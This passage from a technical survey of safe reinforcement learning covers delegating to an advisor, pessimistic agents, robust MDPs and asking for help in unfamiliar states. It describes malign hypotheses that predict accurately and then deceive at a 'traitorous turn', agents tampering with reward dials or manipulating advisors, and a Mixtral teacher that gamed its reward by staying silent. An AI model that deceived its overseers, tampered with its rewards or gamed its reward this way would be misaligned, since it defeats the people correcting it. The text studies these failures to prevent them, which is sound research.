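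The second term accounts for mistakes the agent can recover from. τ measures the loss from the worst of them, averaged over the hypotheses. For example, if a flooded engine takes 50 steps to restart, τ is about 50. The agent may end any interval in such a state, for a loss of about τ/*H*. There are about *H*/*T* intervals within one horizon, so the total loss is about τ/*T*. Intervals should therefore be much longer than the time it takes to recover from a mistake.

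The square root comes from the safe but inferior actions that the agent takes while it is still learning from rewards.

The last term is the loss from delegating. The advisor may waste the steps it controls, and the proof counts all *T* steps of an interval as lost if the agent delegates during it. That would give *T*/*H* times the number of delegations, or *T* ln *N*/(ηε*H*). The last term has a second η in its denominator because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, which the agent may do with a probability of only η.

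Lowering η makes it less likely that the agent discards the truth, but it also means more delegation and slower learning. Lengthening *T* spreads the cost of recoverable mistakes over more steps but makes every delegation more expensive. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and *T* grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. Regret is then of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except for a small probability that it is larger. Leaving out every other factor, the rates work out as follows:

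| Horizon | Regret bound | Delegations | Share of steps delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | one in a thousand |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 100 | one in a million |
| 1 trillion | 0.001 | 1,000 | one in a billion |

Making the horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the regret bound to a tenth and requires ten times as many delegations. Over a very long horizon, the agent therefore needs the advisor for only a tiny fraction of its steps.

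The factors left out of the table are large. *More precise regret bound for DRL* (2018) made most of them explicit, and the 2019 paper gives the regret under any one hypothesis as at most

$$C\left(\frac{N^{6}\ln N}{H}\,(\tau+1)\left(A+\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{1/4}$$

With three actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 0 and, for illustration, *C* = 1, the bound for two hypotheses falls to 0.1 at a horizon of about 6 million steps. For 100 hypotheses, it takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or about 19 million years at a thousand steps per second. The horizon grows this quickly partly because a bound on the average regret over *N* hypotheses allows one of them to have *N* times the average. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions. As it stands, the theorem shows that regret goes to zero in environments with traps, but it shouldn't be read as an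 estimate of how long that takes.

Always delegating would not have achieved this. If all the actions are safe, even an advisor who acts at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε, and an agent that always copies such an advisor never reduces its regret.

### What the theorem requires

The paper covers environments with finitely many states and actions and a finite list of hypotheses. A commenter on the 2017 post suspected that the result holds only for ergodic environments, which have no traps, because the proof discards states that the agent can't reach from the start. That seems to be a misreading. The broken machine is reachable from the working one, so the proof keeps it, and the proof doesn't require a way back.

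*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a countable set of environments is learnable if every finite subset is. Kosoy uses this to extend her result to countably many hypotheses, though without the rate. The paper also proves that if a countable set is learnable, any Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives every member nonzero weight learns it. If some algorithm's regret averages 0.001 over the prior, the Bayes-optimal agent's average can't be higher, so its regret under a hypothesis with weight 0.01 is at most 0.1. This bound goes to zero as the average regret goes to zero.

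Delegation answers the worry about paranoid priors, such as that of an agent that never raises its left arm for fear of hell. The agent can safely test this fear by watching its advisor. If raising the left arm led to hell, a sane advisor would never do it, so the first time the advisor raises its left arm, the agent can rule out that hypothesis. Delegation overcomes Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors in the same way.

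Realizability now requires the agent's list of hypotheses to contain the correct pair of environment and advisor. In the earlier machine example, both colored buttons are fatal on a hot day, but neither of the agent's two hypotheses allows for this. On a cool day the agent delegates, sees the advisor press red and becomes certain that red is safe. On the first hot day the advisor would have rested, but the agent no longer has any doubt, so it presses red without asking. Schemes that don't need a finite list of hypotheses try to avoid this by having the agent ask whenever a state looks unfamiliar.

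All the hypotheses must also share one reward function. The horizon must be long enough for the theorem to apply, and the designer must fix it in advance because η and *T* depend on it. Running an agent tuned for 10,000 steps with η = 0.1 for 100 million steps doesn't make it safer. The chance that it discarded the true hypothesis early on doesn't shrink, and if it did, it loses nearly all the reward over the longer horizon.

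### Corrupt states

Kosoy has extended the scheme to environments where the reward signal and the advisor can become unreliable. She calls the states where this happens corrupt, and they include states in which the agent has tampered with its own reward channel or manipulated the advisor. In one example, something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards. An agent that trusts its reward signal would find such a state very attractive.

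She described the remedy in a reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written about her work. In each hypothesis, the designer replaces all the corrupt states with a single state that the agent can't leave and that always gives zero reward. Corruption then becomes an ordinary trap, and the same algorithm avoids it. The rate stays at (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Suppose the green button gives a reward of 0.8, which the agent reads from a dial. Turning a screw behind the dial makes it show 1 at every step from then on. Under one hypothesis, the dial was reading too low and the screw corrects it, so turning the screw is optimal and the advisor does so with probability 0.1. Under the other, the screw breaks the dial, and the advisor never turns it. The agent can't find out which hypothesis is true by turning the screw, since the dial would show 1 either way.

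If the agent draws the first hypothesis, it considers turning the screw. The advisor would never do this under the second hypothesis, so the agent delegates. Each time the advisor leaves the screw alone, the odds on the first hypothesis fall by a tenth. With equal starting weights and η = 0.1, the agent discards the first hypothesis after 21 delegations and never turns the screw. If it had seen the advisor turn the screw even once, it would have discarded the second hypothesis instead.

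The formal version changes the sanity condition. In every uncorrupt state, Kosoy requires the advisor to avoid traps, sometimes act nearly optimally, and also never take an action that could lead to a corrupt state. Some nearly optimal action must also be certain to avoid corruption, because otherwise the safe policies would lose long-run value. If a state is uncorrupt under two hypotheses, both must assign it the same reward, which makes the reward signal trustworthy until corruption occurs.

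The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, explained in its announcement *New paper* (2019) that Kosoy left this result out of the paper for lack of space. It added that the same protection covers harmful self-modifications, which are also traps. Kosoy called the requirement unrealistic for people, since it assumes that the advisor can already avoid every catastrophe.

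In practice corruption is more often partial, as when flattery slightly distorts somebody's judgment. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL* (2017) allows for this in the inverse version. Suppose that after a certain event the advisor may underrate the loss from each action by up to δ. The theorem still holds if, before the event, the advisor's extra reluctance to let it happen was at least about δ times the remaining horizon. For a horizon of 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, the advisor must treat the actions that lead to the event as losing an extra 0.1 of normalized value. If δ is 0.001, the extra loss is 10, which is ten times the most value the agent could ever get, so the advisor must avoid the event much more strongly than the real loss would justify.

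### Hypotheses that are right until it matters

Kosoy's other extension concerns an agent with a very rich prior, such as one covering all computable environments. Some hypotheses in that prior may contain models of agents with their own goals. Such a hypothesis could predict accurately for a long time, because accuracy keeps its weight up, and then make a false prediction when doing so would lead the real agent to do something irreversible. Kosoy calls these malign hypotheses and the moment of change a traitorous turn. To the real agent, the mistake looks like ordinary ignorance about its environment, but the modeled agent makes it deliberately.

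Suppose that under the true hypothesis red always runs the machine. The deceptive hypothesis is identical for the first 999 steps, but on the thousandth step red becomes fatal and blue becomes safe. No observation in the first 999 steps changes the relative weights of the two. An agent that followed the hypothesis with the most weight would press blue on the thousandth step if that were the deceptive one.

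The delegating agent notices that the hypotheses now disagree about what the advisor might do. Whichever hypothesis it has drawn, another implies that the advisor would never take the action the agent is considering, so the agent delegates. The advisor either presses red or rests, and if it rests, the question stays open until the agent delegates again. Once the advisor presses red, the agent can rule out the deceptive hypothesis. The agent doesn't need to recognize deception for this to work, since it would do the same if the false hypothesis were an honest mistake.

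The agent has to delegate more when there are many deceptive hypotheses. If a thousand of them each start to mislead the agent at a different step, it has to delegate at least a thousand times, although its initial entropy was only ln 1,001, or about 6.9. Each delegation eliminates a hypothesis with a weight of around a thousandth, so it yields little information. A designer who wants the agent to withstand many such hypotheses has to set η very low and accept more delegation.

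The true hypothesis must also still have weight when the turn comes. If all *N* hypotheses start with equal weight and η is below 1/*N*, the true one starts above the threshold. But if the prior favors simple hypotheses, a deceptive one might start with a weight of 0.95 and the true one with 0.05. With η = 0.1, the agent would discard the true hypothesis immediately and, a thousand steps later, press the fatal button without consulting the advisor. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a related weakness. Its agent approaches optimality under any prior that includes the true hypothesis, but how fast it does so depends on the prior, and the post leaves open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior.

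## Planning for the worst plausible model

Kosoy's delegating agent plans as if one hypothesis were true and uses the others only to decide when to ask. An agent could instead plan for all of them at once by choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value across the hypotheses.

Suppose again that the agent can press the green button, worth 0.8, or the unmarked one, which either gives 1 forever or breaks the machine. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the two cases by their probabilities. A worst-case planner with both hypotheses in its set presses green however unlikely the bad case is, so its behavior depends heavily on which hypotheses are in the set.

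### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard version of this idea is the robust MDP, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces back to 1973. Instead of one estimate of the transition probabilities, the planner has a set 𝒫 of candidates. Writing *V* for the normalized value of policy π under candidate *P*, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ V(\pi,P)$$

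This is a game in which the planner picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the candidate in 𝒫 that gives that policy the lowest value. If 𝒫 contains the true probabilities with 95% confidence, then the policy's true value is at least its worst-case value with at least 95% confidence, because whenever 𝒫 contains the true probabilities, the adversary could have picked them.

The planner can still learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, and both states lead straight back to the start. The planner doesn't know which action is which. If it has to follow the same rule on every visit, it can do no better than toss a coin each time. If it can remember, it tosses a coin once, sees where it ends up and chooses correctly from then on. This is like the machine with worn-off labels, except that every breakdown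 is repaired at once. When the breakdown is permanent, the planner learns too late, unless it first gets a harmless clue, such as the lamp that glows the color of the fatal button.

For an arbitrary set 𝒫, even computing the worst-case value of one given policy can be NP-hard. Most work therefore assumes that the adversary can choose the transitions out of each state separately, an assumption called rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui, both in 2005, with a version in which the adversary chooses separately for each action as well. The worst-case value of a state then satisfies

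$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\Big[(1-\gamma)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

and a computer can solve this step by step, much like an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that rectangular sets are in general the only ones for which this kind of calculation works.

Rectangularity can remove the information that makes safe learning possible. Suppose that in one model of the machine the lamp glows red and the red button is fatal, and in the other the lamp glows blue and the blue button is fatal. If both models specify what the buttons do for either lamp color, an adversary who chooses a model separately in each state can combine them, so that the lamp glows red and the blue button is fatal. Looking at the lamp then doesn't improve the worst case. The remedies described so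 far all depend on what the agent sees in one state ruling something out in another.

### Why a uniform margin for error fails

Grand-Clément notes that in applications 𝒫 usually contains every model within some distance of an estimate. The natural version for avoiding traps, which assumes that every transition may be off by a small amount *e*, fails at long horizons.

Suppose the environment contains a trap that pays 0 forever. The adversary takes a share *e* of the probability from every transition and redirects it to the trap, which keeps each transition within the margin. Whatever policy the agent follows, its chance of still being outside the trap after *t* steps is at most (1 − *e*)^*t*. Rewards are at most 1, so the worst-case value of every policy is at most

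$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}(1-e)^{t}=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma e}$$

This has the same form as the earlier value of a run button that breaks the machine with probability *e*, but now it limits every policy, including the harmless ones. For any fixed *e* it goes to 0 as the horizon grows. With *e* = 0.001, a planner whose model has run and green as harmless and force as fatal gets these worst-case values:

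| Horizon | Always run | Always green | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.000001 |

At a horizon of a million steps, a planner that rounds values to the nearest hundredth gives run and force the same value. In the limit, all three values are 0, so every action, including force, passes Kosoy's test for a safe action.

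A planner with exact arithmetic would still avoid force, but it would not guard against the danger the margin was meant to cover. The margin shrinks the values of run and green by the same factor, so it never changes which one the planner ranks higher. Suppose run actually breaks the machine one time in a thousand and green is harmless. Even though the designer has guessed the size of the error exactly, at a horizon of 10,000 the planner presses run, just as it would with no margin.

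The planner needs to know that some transitions are harmless. If it removes the margin only from green, green's worst-case value returns to 0.8 and the planner chooses it at a horizon of 10,000. At a horizon of 100 it still correctly chooses run. More generally, the planner needs a group of states where, in each state, it knows at least one action that is certain to keep it inside the group. In a finite MDP without such a group, the adversary can eventually push any policy into the trap. The group serves the same purpose as the starting set of safe states in exploring outward, and the planner must get it from a source other than the margin.

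Another way to measure distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if a candidate gives any probability to an outcome that the estimate rules out. A set of models within a finite KL divergence of the estimate therefore never adds a new route into a trap, and the worst-case values no longer collapse. But if nobody has yet seen run break the machine, the estimated probability that it does is also zero, and the set contains no model in which run can break it. The planner then presses run just as it would with no margin.

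Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also object to robust planning's assumption that the agent approximately knows all the transition probabilities. They argue that to learn them, the agent would have to observe every failure that the robust policy is supposed to avoid.

### Sets of probabilities in infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's 2023 research agenda lists traps and the absence of the true model as separate problems. One approach it proposes for the second is infra-Bayesianism, which applies the worst-case rule inside each hypothesis. For each policy, an ordinary hypothesis gives a single probability distribution over what the agent will observe, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its simplest form, gives a set of distributions. The agent values a policy at its lowest expected reward over that set. Kosoy calls the imaginary adversary that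 picks the worst distribution Murphy.

A hypothesis of this kind can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For the machine whose colored buttons are both fatal on hot days, an infra-Bayesian agent could hold the hypothesis that red is safe on cool days and that either button might do anything on hot ones. The set of environments this hypothesis allows includes the real machine, although the agent never described it exactly, and if there is a rest button the agent rests on hot days. Someone still has to allow for hot days being different. A hypothesis that left every day open would make every press worthless in the worst case, as the uniform margin does at long horizons.

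Kosoy's agenda also mentions a softer version, in which Murphy may choose any environment but incurs a penalty equal to its distance from the hypothesis. If the distance is total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the penalty is at least as large as Murphy's gain. For example, shifting 0.3 of the probability lowers the agent's normalized value by at most 0.3 and incurs a penalty of 0.3. The agent therefore plans as if the original hypothesis were exactly true.

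None of this solves the two-button machine problem. The agent's list of possible environments already included the true one, and the agent can't learn which button is fatal by representing its ignorance better.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent takes its set of models from its own posterior and gets its knowledge of what is harmless from an advisor. It starts with a countable list of world-models and another of advisor-models, and gives every entry some prior weight. Both kinds of model may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the environment need not be an MDP or let the agent return to earlier states. At each step the agent does the following:

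1. It updates the weights of the world-models by Bayes's rule, and those of the advisor-models from the actions it has seen the advisor choose.
2. It takes the likeliest world-models, one at a time, until their total weight exceeds a fixed share β.
3. It finds the policy with the highest minimum value over those models. That minimum is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one advisor-model at random from its posterior and calculates what the advisor's policy would be worth if both were correct.
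5. It adds a random positive number to the pessimistic value. If the result is still below the advisor's sampled value, or if the pessimistic value is 0, it lets the advisor act. Otherwise it takes the first action of its own policy.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that the unmarked button gives a reward of 1 forever and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it breaks the machine. With β = 0.85, the set contains only the first hypothesis, so the agent presses the unmarked button. With β = 0.95, the set contains both hypotheses. The unmarked button is then worth almost nothing in the worst case, so the pessimistic policy is to press the green button for a reward of 0.8.

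To decide whether to defer, the agent draws the favorable hypothesis 90% of the time. In that case, if it also believes that the advisor would press the unmarked button, the sampled value is 1. If the random number is uniform between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, it falls below the difference of 0.2 with probability 0.1, so the agent defers on about 9% of steps. If the advisor presses the unmarked button and the machine keeps working, the agent discards the bad hypothesis and presses the button itself from then on. If the advisor keeps choosing green, the agent gradually stops expecting anything else, asks less often and stays with green.

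### Matching the advisor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for every β between 0 and 1, the agent's probability of deferring and any amount by which its policy falls short of the advisor's both shrink to zero with probability 1. The result requires the true environment to be among the world-models and the advisor's policy to be among the advisor-models. Real rewards must also stay above some small positive number, so a broken machine would have to give a reward of, say, 0.001. The agent can then reserve 0 for outcomes worse than any it will actually see, and it judges every option to be worth 0 only finitely many times.

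The proof relies on the agent deferring to the advisor as long as some plausible pair of models predicts that the advisor would do better. Deferring gives the agent evidence about the results of the advisor's actions, and the models that keep their weight eventually predict those results correctly. The pessimistic value then includes any advantage the advisor had.

The agent can also do better than its advisor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 0.5. The advisor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its average reward is 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent chooses heads on more than half of its steps, whatever the value of β. An observer could therefore eventually tell even an extremely pessimistic agent from the advisor.

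This result alone offers no protection against traps because, like asymptotic optimality, it measures value from wherever the agent already is. It also gives no rate, and Cohen and Hutter write that they would have liked finite bounds but knew of none for the performance of agents in such general environments.

### Not causing anything for the first time

Protection comes from their second theorem. An event *E* here is any set of situations in which the agent is about to take some action, such as all those in which it is about to press blue. Let μ be the true environment and *w*(μ) its prior weight. Then the probability that the agent itself ever makes *E* happen for the first time is at most

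$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here *c_E* is a positive constant that depends on the event. For any given event, the designer can make the probability as small as desired by raising β towards 1. The agent may still let the advisor cause *E*.

The proof uses a second world-model that is identical to the true one until *E* happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. The constant *c_E* is the prior weight of this model divided by that of the true one. Until *E* happens, the two models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the second model's weight is above 1 − β, it must be in the agent's set, because the models left out have a total weight below 1 − β. Any plan that begins by causing *E* then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent follows a better plan if it has one and otherwise defers.

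The bound accounts for the chance that misleading evidence pushes the true model's weight too low. For example, the probability that this weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.

The second model is a hell hypothesis like the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. A Bayes-optimal agent averages over its hypotheses, so the prior had to give hell nearly all the weight to deter it. A worst-case planner is deterred even if the hypothesis has very little weight, as long as it is in the set of models the planner considers. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore treats anything new as possibly fatal and relies on the advisor to show it what is harmless.

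A program must be able to tell from the history and the proposed action whether *E* is about to happen, within time and memory limits that the designer sets in advance. The list of world-models must include every model that can run within those limits. The designer doesn't have to describe *E* or even know that it is a danger. A program can easily check whether the agent is about to press blue, but checking whether the agent is about to enter a trap may take more computation than the limits allow.

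Cohen and Hutter show that if a program within the limits can recognize actions the advisor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to 0 as β approaches 1. So if the advisor never enters a trap, the agent probably never does either.

The theorem no longer protects against an event once the advisor has caused it. If run breaks the machine one time in a thousand, the advisor can easily press it ten times without harm, and "pressing run" is then no longer unprecedented. "Pressing run for the eleventh time" is still unprecedented, and so is every later count. But with a fixed β, the theorem covers only events whose hell models start with enough weight, so sooner or later the agent has to judge run by its estimate of *p*.

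Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from tampering with its rewards. In the earlier example, turning a screw made a dial show 1, and the agent didn't know whether this corrected the dial or broke it. If both hypotheses are in the set, turning the screw has very little value in the worst case, so the agent presses green instead. They offer this argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim it is conclusive.

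### What a high β costs

A β of 0.99 is often far too low for the second theorem to give a useful bound. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its description and that it takes 20 bits to describe *E*. Then *c_E* is about one in a million. Even if the agent is already certain of the true environment, the theorem needs β = 0.99999999 to guarantee a risk below 1%. At β = 0.99 the bound is about 10,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act for a long time first, which makes *w*(μ) large in practice. That doesn't raise *c_E*, because no observation distinguishes the two models until *E* happens.

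Raising β puts more models in the set, so the agent needs more evidence before it will use a rewarding action. Suppose it initially considers all values of *p* for the run button equally likely and knows that green is harmless. After *n* harmless presses, the worst value in its set is about ln(1/(1 − β))/*n*. Run beats green only when this value is below 0.25/*H*, which takes about 4*H* ln(1/(1 − β)) presses. At a horizon of 10,000, that is about 184,000 presses for β = 0.99 and 737,000 for β = 0.99999999.

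The advisor has to make all of these presses because the agent prefers green until it has seen enough of them. With random numbers between 0 and 2, the agent defers on at most 10% of steps. So even at β = 0.99, it needs at least 1.8 million steps, or 184 horizons, to become willing to press a button that may be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter still expect a 99% pessimistic agent to beat a human advisor, because they tentatively think people "very often" miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. This seems plausible for 99%, but the safety theorem may need a pessimism level β much closer to 1, and the argument gets weaker as β rises. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments from 2003 that found extreme worst-case planning more harmful than helpful.

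The agent is practical to run only with very simple classes of models, because the algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix goes through every possible history up to the point where later rewards no longer matter. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, that point is 459 steps ahead. Even with only two actions, two observations and two rewards, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ such histories. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep the agent's useful properties, but they don't prove that any will.

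### Pessimism about the advisor

Later work applies the same idea to imitation, where the agent only has to predict what its advisor would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, claim the first finite error bounds for an agent in general environments without resets. Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the advisor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help.

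Suppose one model has the advisor press red with probability 0.7 and rest with probability 0.3, and the other gives each action probability 0.5. The imitator presses red with probability 0.5, rests with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the advisor to take any action, so it never takes one that the advisor would never take. The designer can make the chance that the true model ever drops out of the set as small as they like.

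They also prove that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, over all time, is finite. The probability of asking can therefore exceed any fixed positive level on only finitely many steps, though the number of requests may still grow without limit. For example, if the agent asks with probability 1/√*t* at step *t*, the sum of the cubes is finite, but the agent makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

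*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this imitator to repair a common way of constraining reward-seeking agents. Developers train a model to imitate trusted people, then train it further on rewards while limiting its KL divergence from the imitator. This limit can fail because an ordinary Bayesian imitator has to leave some probability on models that, like Kosoy's malign hypotheses, match the advisor until something unprecedented happens and then pursue maximum reward. Once a simple unprecedented event occurs, the agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy with only a small increase in KL divergence, and the bound on that increase doesn't depend on how many demonstrations the imitator has seen.

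An experiment with the language model Mixtral tested part of this argument. The model was trained to play a teacher and rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. This supports the argument's account of how the limit fails, although the failure in this case was only poor teaching.

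The same limit is at least as strict when measured from the pessimistic imitator as when measured from the real advisor, provided that the true model stays in the set. Sometimes no policy will satisfy it, so the agent must be able to do nothing and ask for help. This part remains theoretical, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues said that how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation was an open question. Training several models and comparing their predictions might help, but they were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

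## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

The pessimistic imitator asks for help when its models of the advisor disagree, so its safety depends on having the right model in its list. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks when the current state is too far from the states it has already asked about, so it doesn't need a list of environments. In the earlier hot-day example, the delegating agent pressed a fatal button without asking. This agent would ask, as long as the temperature is part of the state.

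### Surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* starts with an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, which is any irreparable error. In each of *T* rounds, the agent observes a state and either chooses an action or asks an advisor, who shows which action they would take. The payoff μ_t(*s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* causes no catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has happened before. By the chain rule of probability, the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all *T* rounds, even if the rounds aren't independent.

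To survive a million rounds with probability 0.99, the agent must keep its average risk to about one in a hundred million per round. Ordinary online learning theory sums payoffs and requires only that average regret per round go to zero. By that standard, a learner could make 1,000 fatal mistakes in a million rounds and have an average regret of just 0.001.

Writing π for the advisor's policy, Plaut and colleagues define regret as

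$$R_T=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If the advisor would survive all the rounds with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.96, the regret is about 0.03. The aim is for both this total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as *T* grows. The advisor may be far from perfect, and low regret only guarantees that the agent does nearly as well as the advisor.

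The agent never observes the payoffs, so it learns only from the advisor's answers and behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are. This reflects practice, where people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

### What one answer reveals about nearby states

An answer about one state is useful elsewhere only if something connects the two. The assumption that does this is local generalization. Describe each state by *n* numbers, so that any two states have a distance between them. Then there must be a constant *L* such that, for all states *s* and *s′*,

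$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Both terms on the left are payoffs in state *s*, the first for the action the advisor would take there and the second for the action the advisor would take in *s′*. Using the advisor's action from a nearby state may therefore reduce safety slightly, by an amount at most proportional to the distance between the states.

Suppose the machine has a thermometer that reads between 0 and 1. The run button is harmless up to 0.6. At higher readings, the chance that it breaks the machine equals the amount above 0.6, so it is 5% at 0.65. The advisor presses run up to 0.6 and rests above it. If the agent is at 0.65 and uses the advisor's answer for 0.58, it presses run and takes a 5% risk. The added risk is never more than the distance between the two readings, which is 0.07 here, so the assumption holds with *L* = 1. If the agent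 is below 0.6 and uses an answer from above 0.6, it rests when it could have run, which adds no risk.

SafeMDP, the earlier algorithm for exploring outward, also used a limit on how fast safety can change, which the designer had to supply. Plaut and colleagues show that if each action's payoff changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the advisor always takes the safest action, then local generalization holds with the constant 2*L*. Their agent doesn't need to know *L* or have the states described as numbers. It needs only to be able to compute the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state it has asked about.

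### Follow a learner, but ask when far from home

The agent contains an ordinary online learner, an algorithm that predicts the advisor's action in each state and improves as it sees the correct answers. It also keeps a list of the states in which it asked because they were unfamiliar, with the advisor's answers. The designer chooses a distance ε and a number of random checks *k*. In every round the agent does the following:

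1. The learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent finds the nearest state on its list in which the advisor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, or there is none, the agent asks, takes the advisor's action and adds the state to the list.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. With probability *k*/*T*, whatever happened in the other steps, it also shows the learner the advisor's answer for this round.

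Step 2 checks only past states where the advisor chose the action the learner now proposes, because familiarity depends on the action. If the agent asked at 0.58 and the advisor pressed run, running at 0.59 is familiar. But if the learner proposes resting at 0.59 and the advisor has never rested near there, the agent asks. Step 5 uses random rounds so that the answers the learner receives come from a fair sample of the states the agent meets.

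The agent needs both the learner, which limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check, which limits the harm each mistake can do. Suppose there are a million rounds and one-dimensional states, with ε = 0.001 and *L* = 1. With the distance check alone, an agent that copied the nearest answer could lose up to 0.001 of safety in every round, or up to 1,000 in total, when a total loss of 1 is already ruinous. A learner that never asked about unfamiliar states might be wrong in only a few dozen rounds, but any one of those mistakes could be fatal.

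### Why asking is not enough in general

Local generalization and an advisor aren't enough by themselves. In the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help or face near-certain catastrophe. This earlier result from Plaut and colleagues holds even if the advisor never causes a catastrophe and the algorithm knows *L* and all the states in advance.

Suppose that *L* = 1, there are two actions, and the state in each of 100 million rounds is a random number between 0 and 1. This range has a million equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at both ends of the section, but it dips by one part in two million in the middle, as steeply as local generalization allows. The advisor knows the right action in every section. Because the two actions are equally good at the boundaries, the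 agent can't use the answer in one section to work out the answer in the next.

If the agent asks 10,000 times, at least 99% of the sections contain no questions. The agent has to guess in those sections, so it chooses wrongly about half the time, in about 50 million rounds. Each wrong choice lowers its chance of survival by an average of one part in four million. These risks add up to about 12, so the agent survives with probability about e⁻¹², or a few in a million.

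The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With only 10,000 sections, the agent could ask in nearly all of them. With 100 million, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least about 0.61. The proof, like this example, uses √(*gT*) sections for *g* questions.

### When the advisor's policy is learnable

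The construction works because the advisor's policy could be any of 2^1,000,000 combinations of coin tosses. This kind of freedom is measured by the VC dimension of a set of policies, which is the largest number of states on which the set contains every possible combination of two actions. Policies of the form "run up to some temperature and rest above it" have VC dimension 1, because no such policy rests at 0.3 and runs at 0.5. In the construction, the VC dimension is a million, and it grows without limit as *T* increases.

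The positive theorem requires the agent to know a set of policies that includes the advisor's and is simple in one of two senses. The set can have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the states one at a time can force on the best deterministic learner. Or it can have a finite VC dimension, provided that the states are "smooth", meaning that no group of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. Under either condition, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help go to zero. Ordinary online learning without catastrophes relies on the same conditions.

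Smoothness is needed even for the temperature policies. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can always pick a temperature between the hottest known "run" and the coolest known "rest". But smoothness is a strong assumption for an environment with its own dynamics. In a deterministic environment, where each action leads to a single next state, the baseline must give every such state a probability of at least σ, so there can be at most 1/σ of them. A deterministic environment with infinitely many reachable states is therefore never smooth, and the theorem covers it only for sets of policies with finite Littlestone dimension.

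Plaut and colleagues also have a method for one-dimensional states that doesn't need smoothness. It divides the range into intervals, asks once in each, and copies that answer until the interval has had a fixed number of visits. Then it splits the interval in half and asks again. Unusually, the theorem for this method has explicit constants. For the machine with the thermometer, with *L* = 1 and a million rounds, one choice of interval length gives at most about 158,000 questions and a regret of at most 0.004.

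### From ordinary learning to surviving

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) generalizes this result and extends it to agents that also have to earn reward. It uses three reductions, each of which turns any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

A standard online learner sees the correct answer after every round. In the first reduction, the learner sees the answer in only about *k* random rounds out of *T*. Those rounds are a fair sample, so if the learner makes 10 mistakes in them, it makes about 10*T*/*k* mistakes overall. With a million rounds and answers in 32,000 of them, that is about 310 mistakes.

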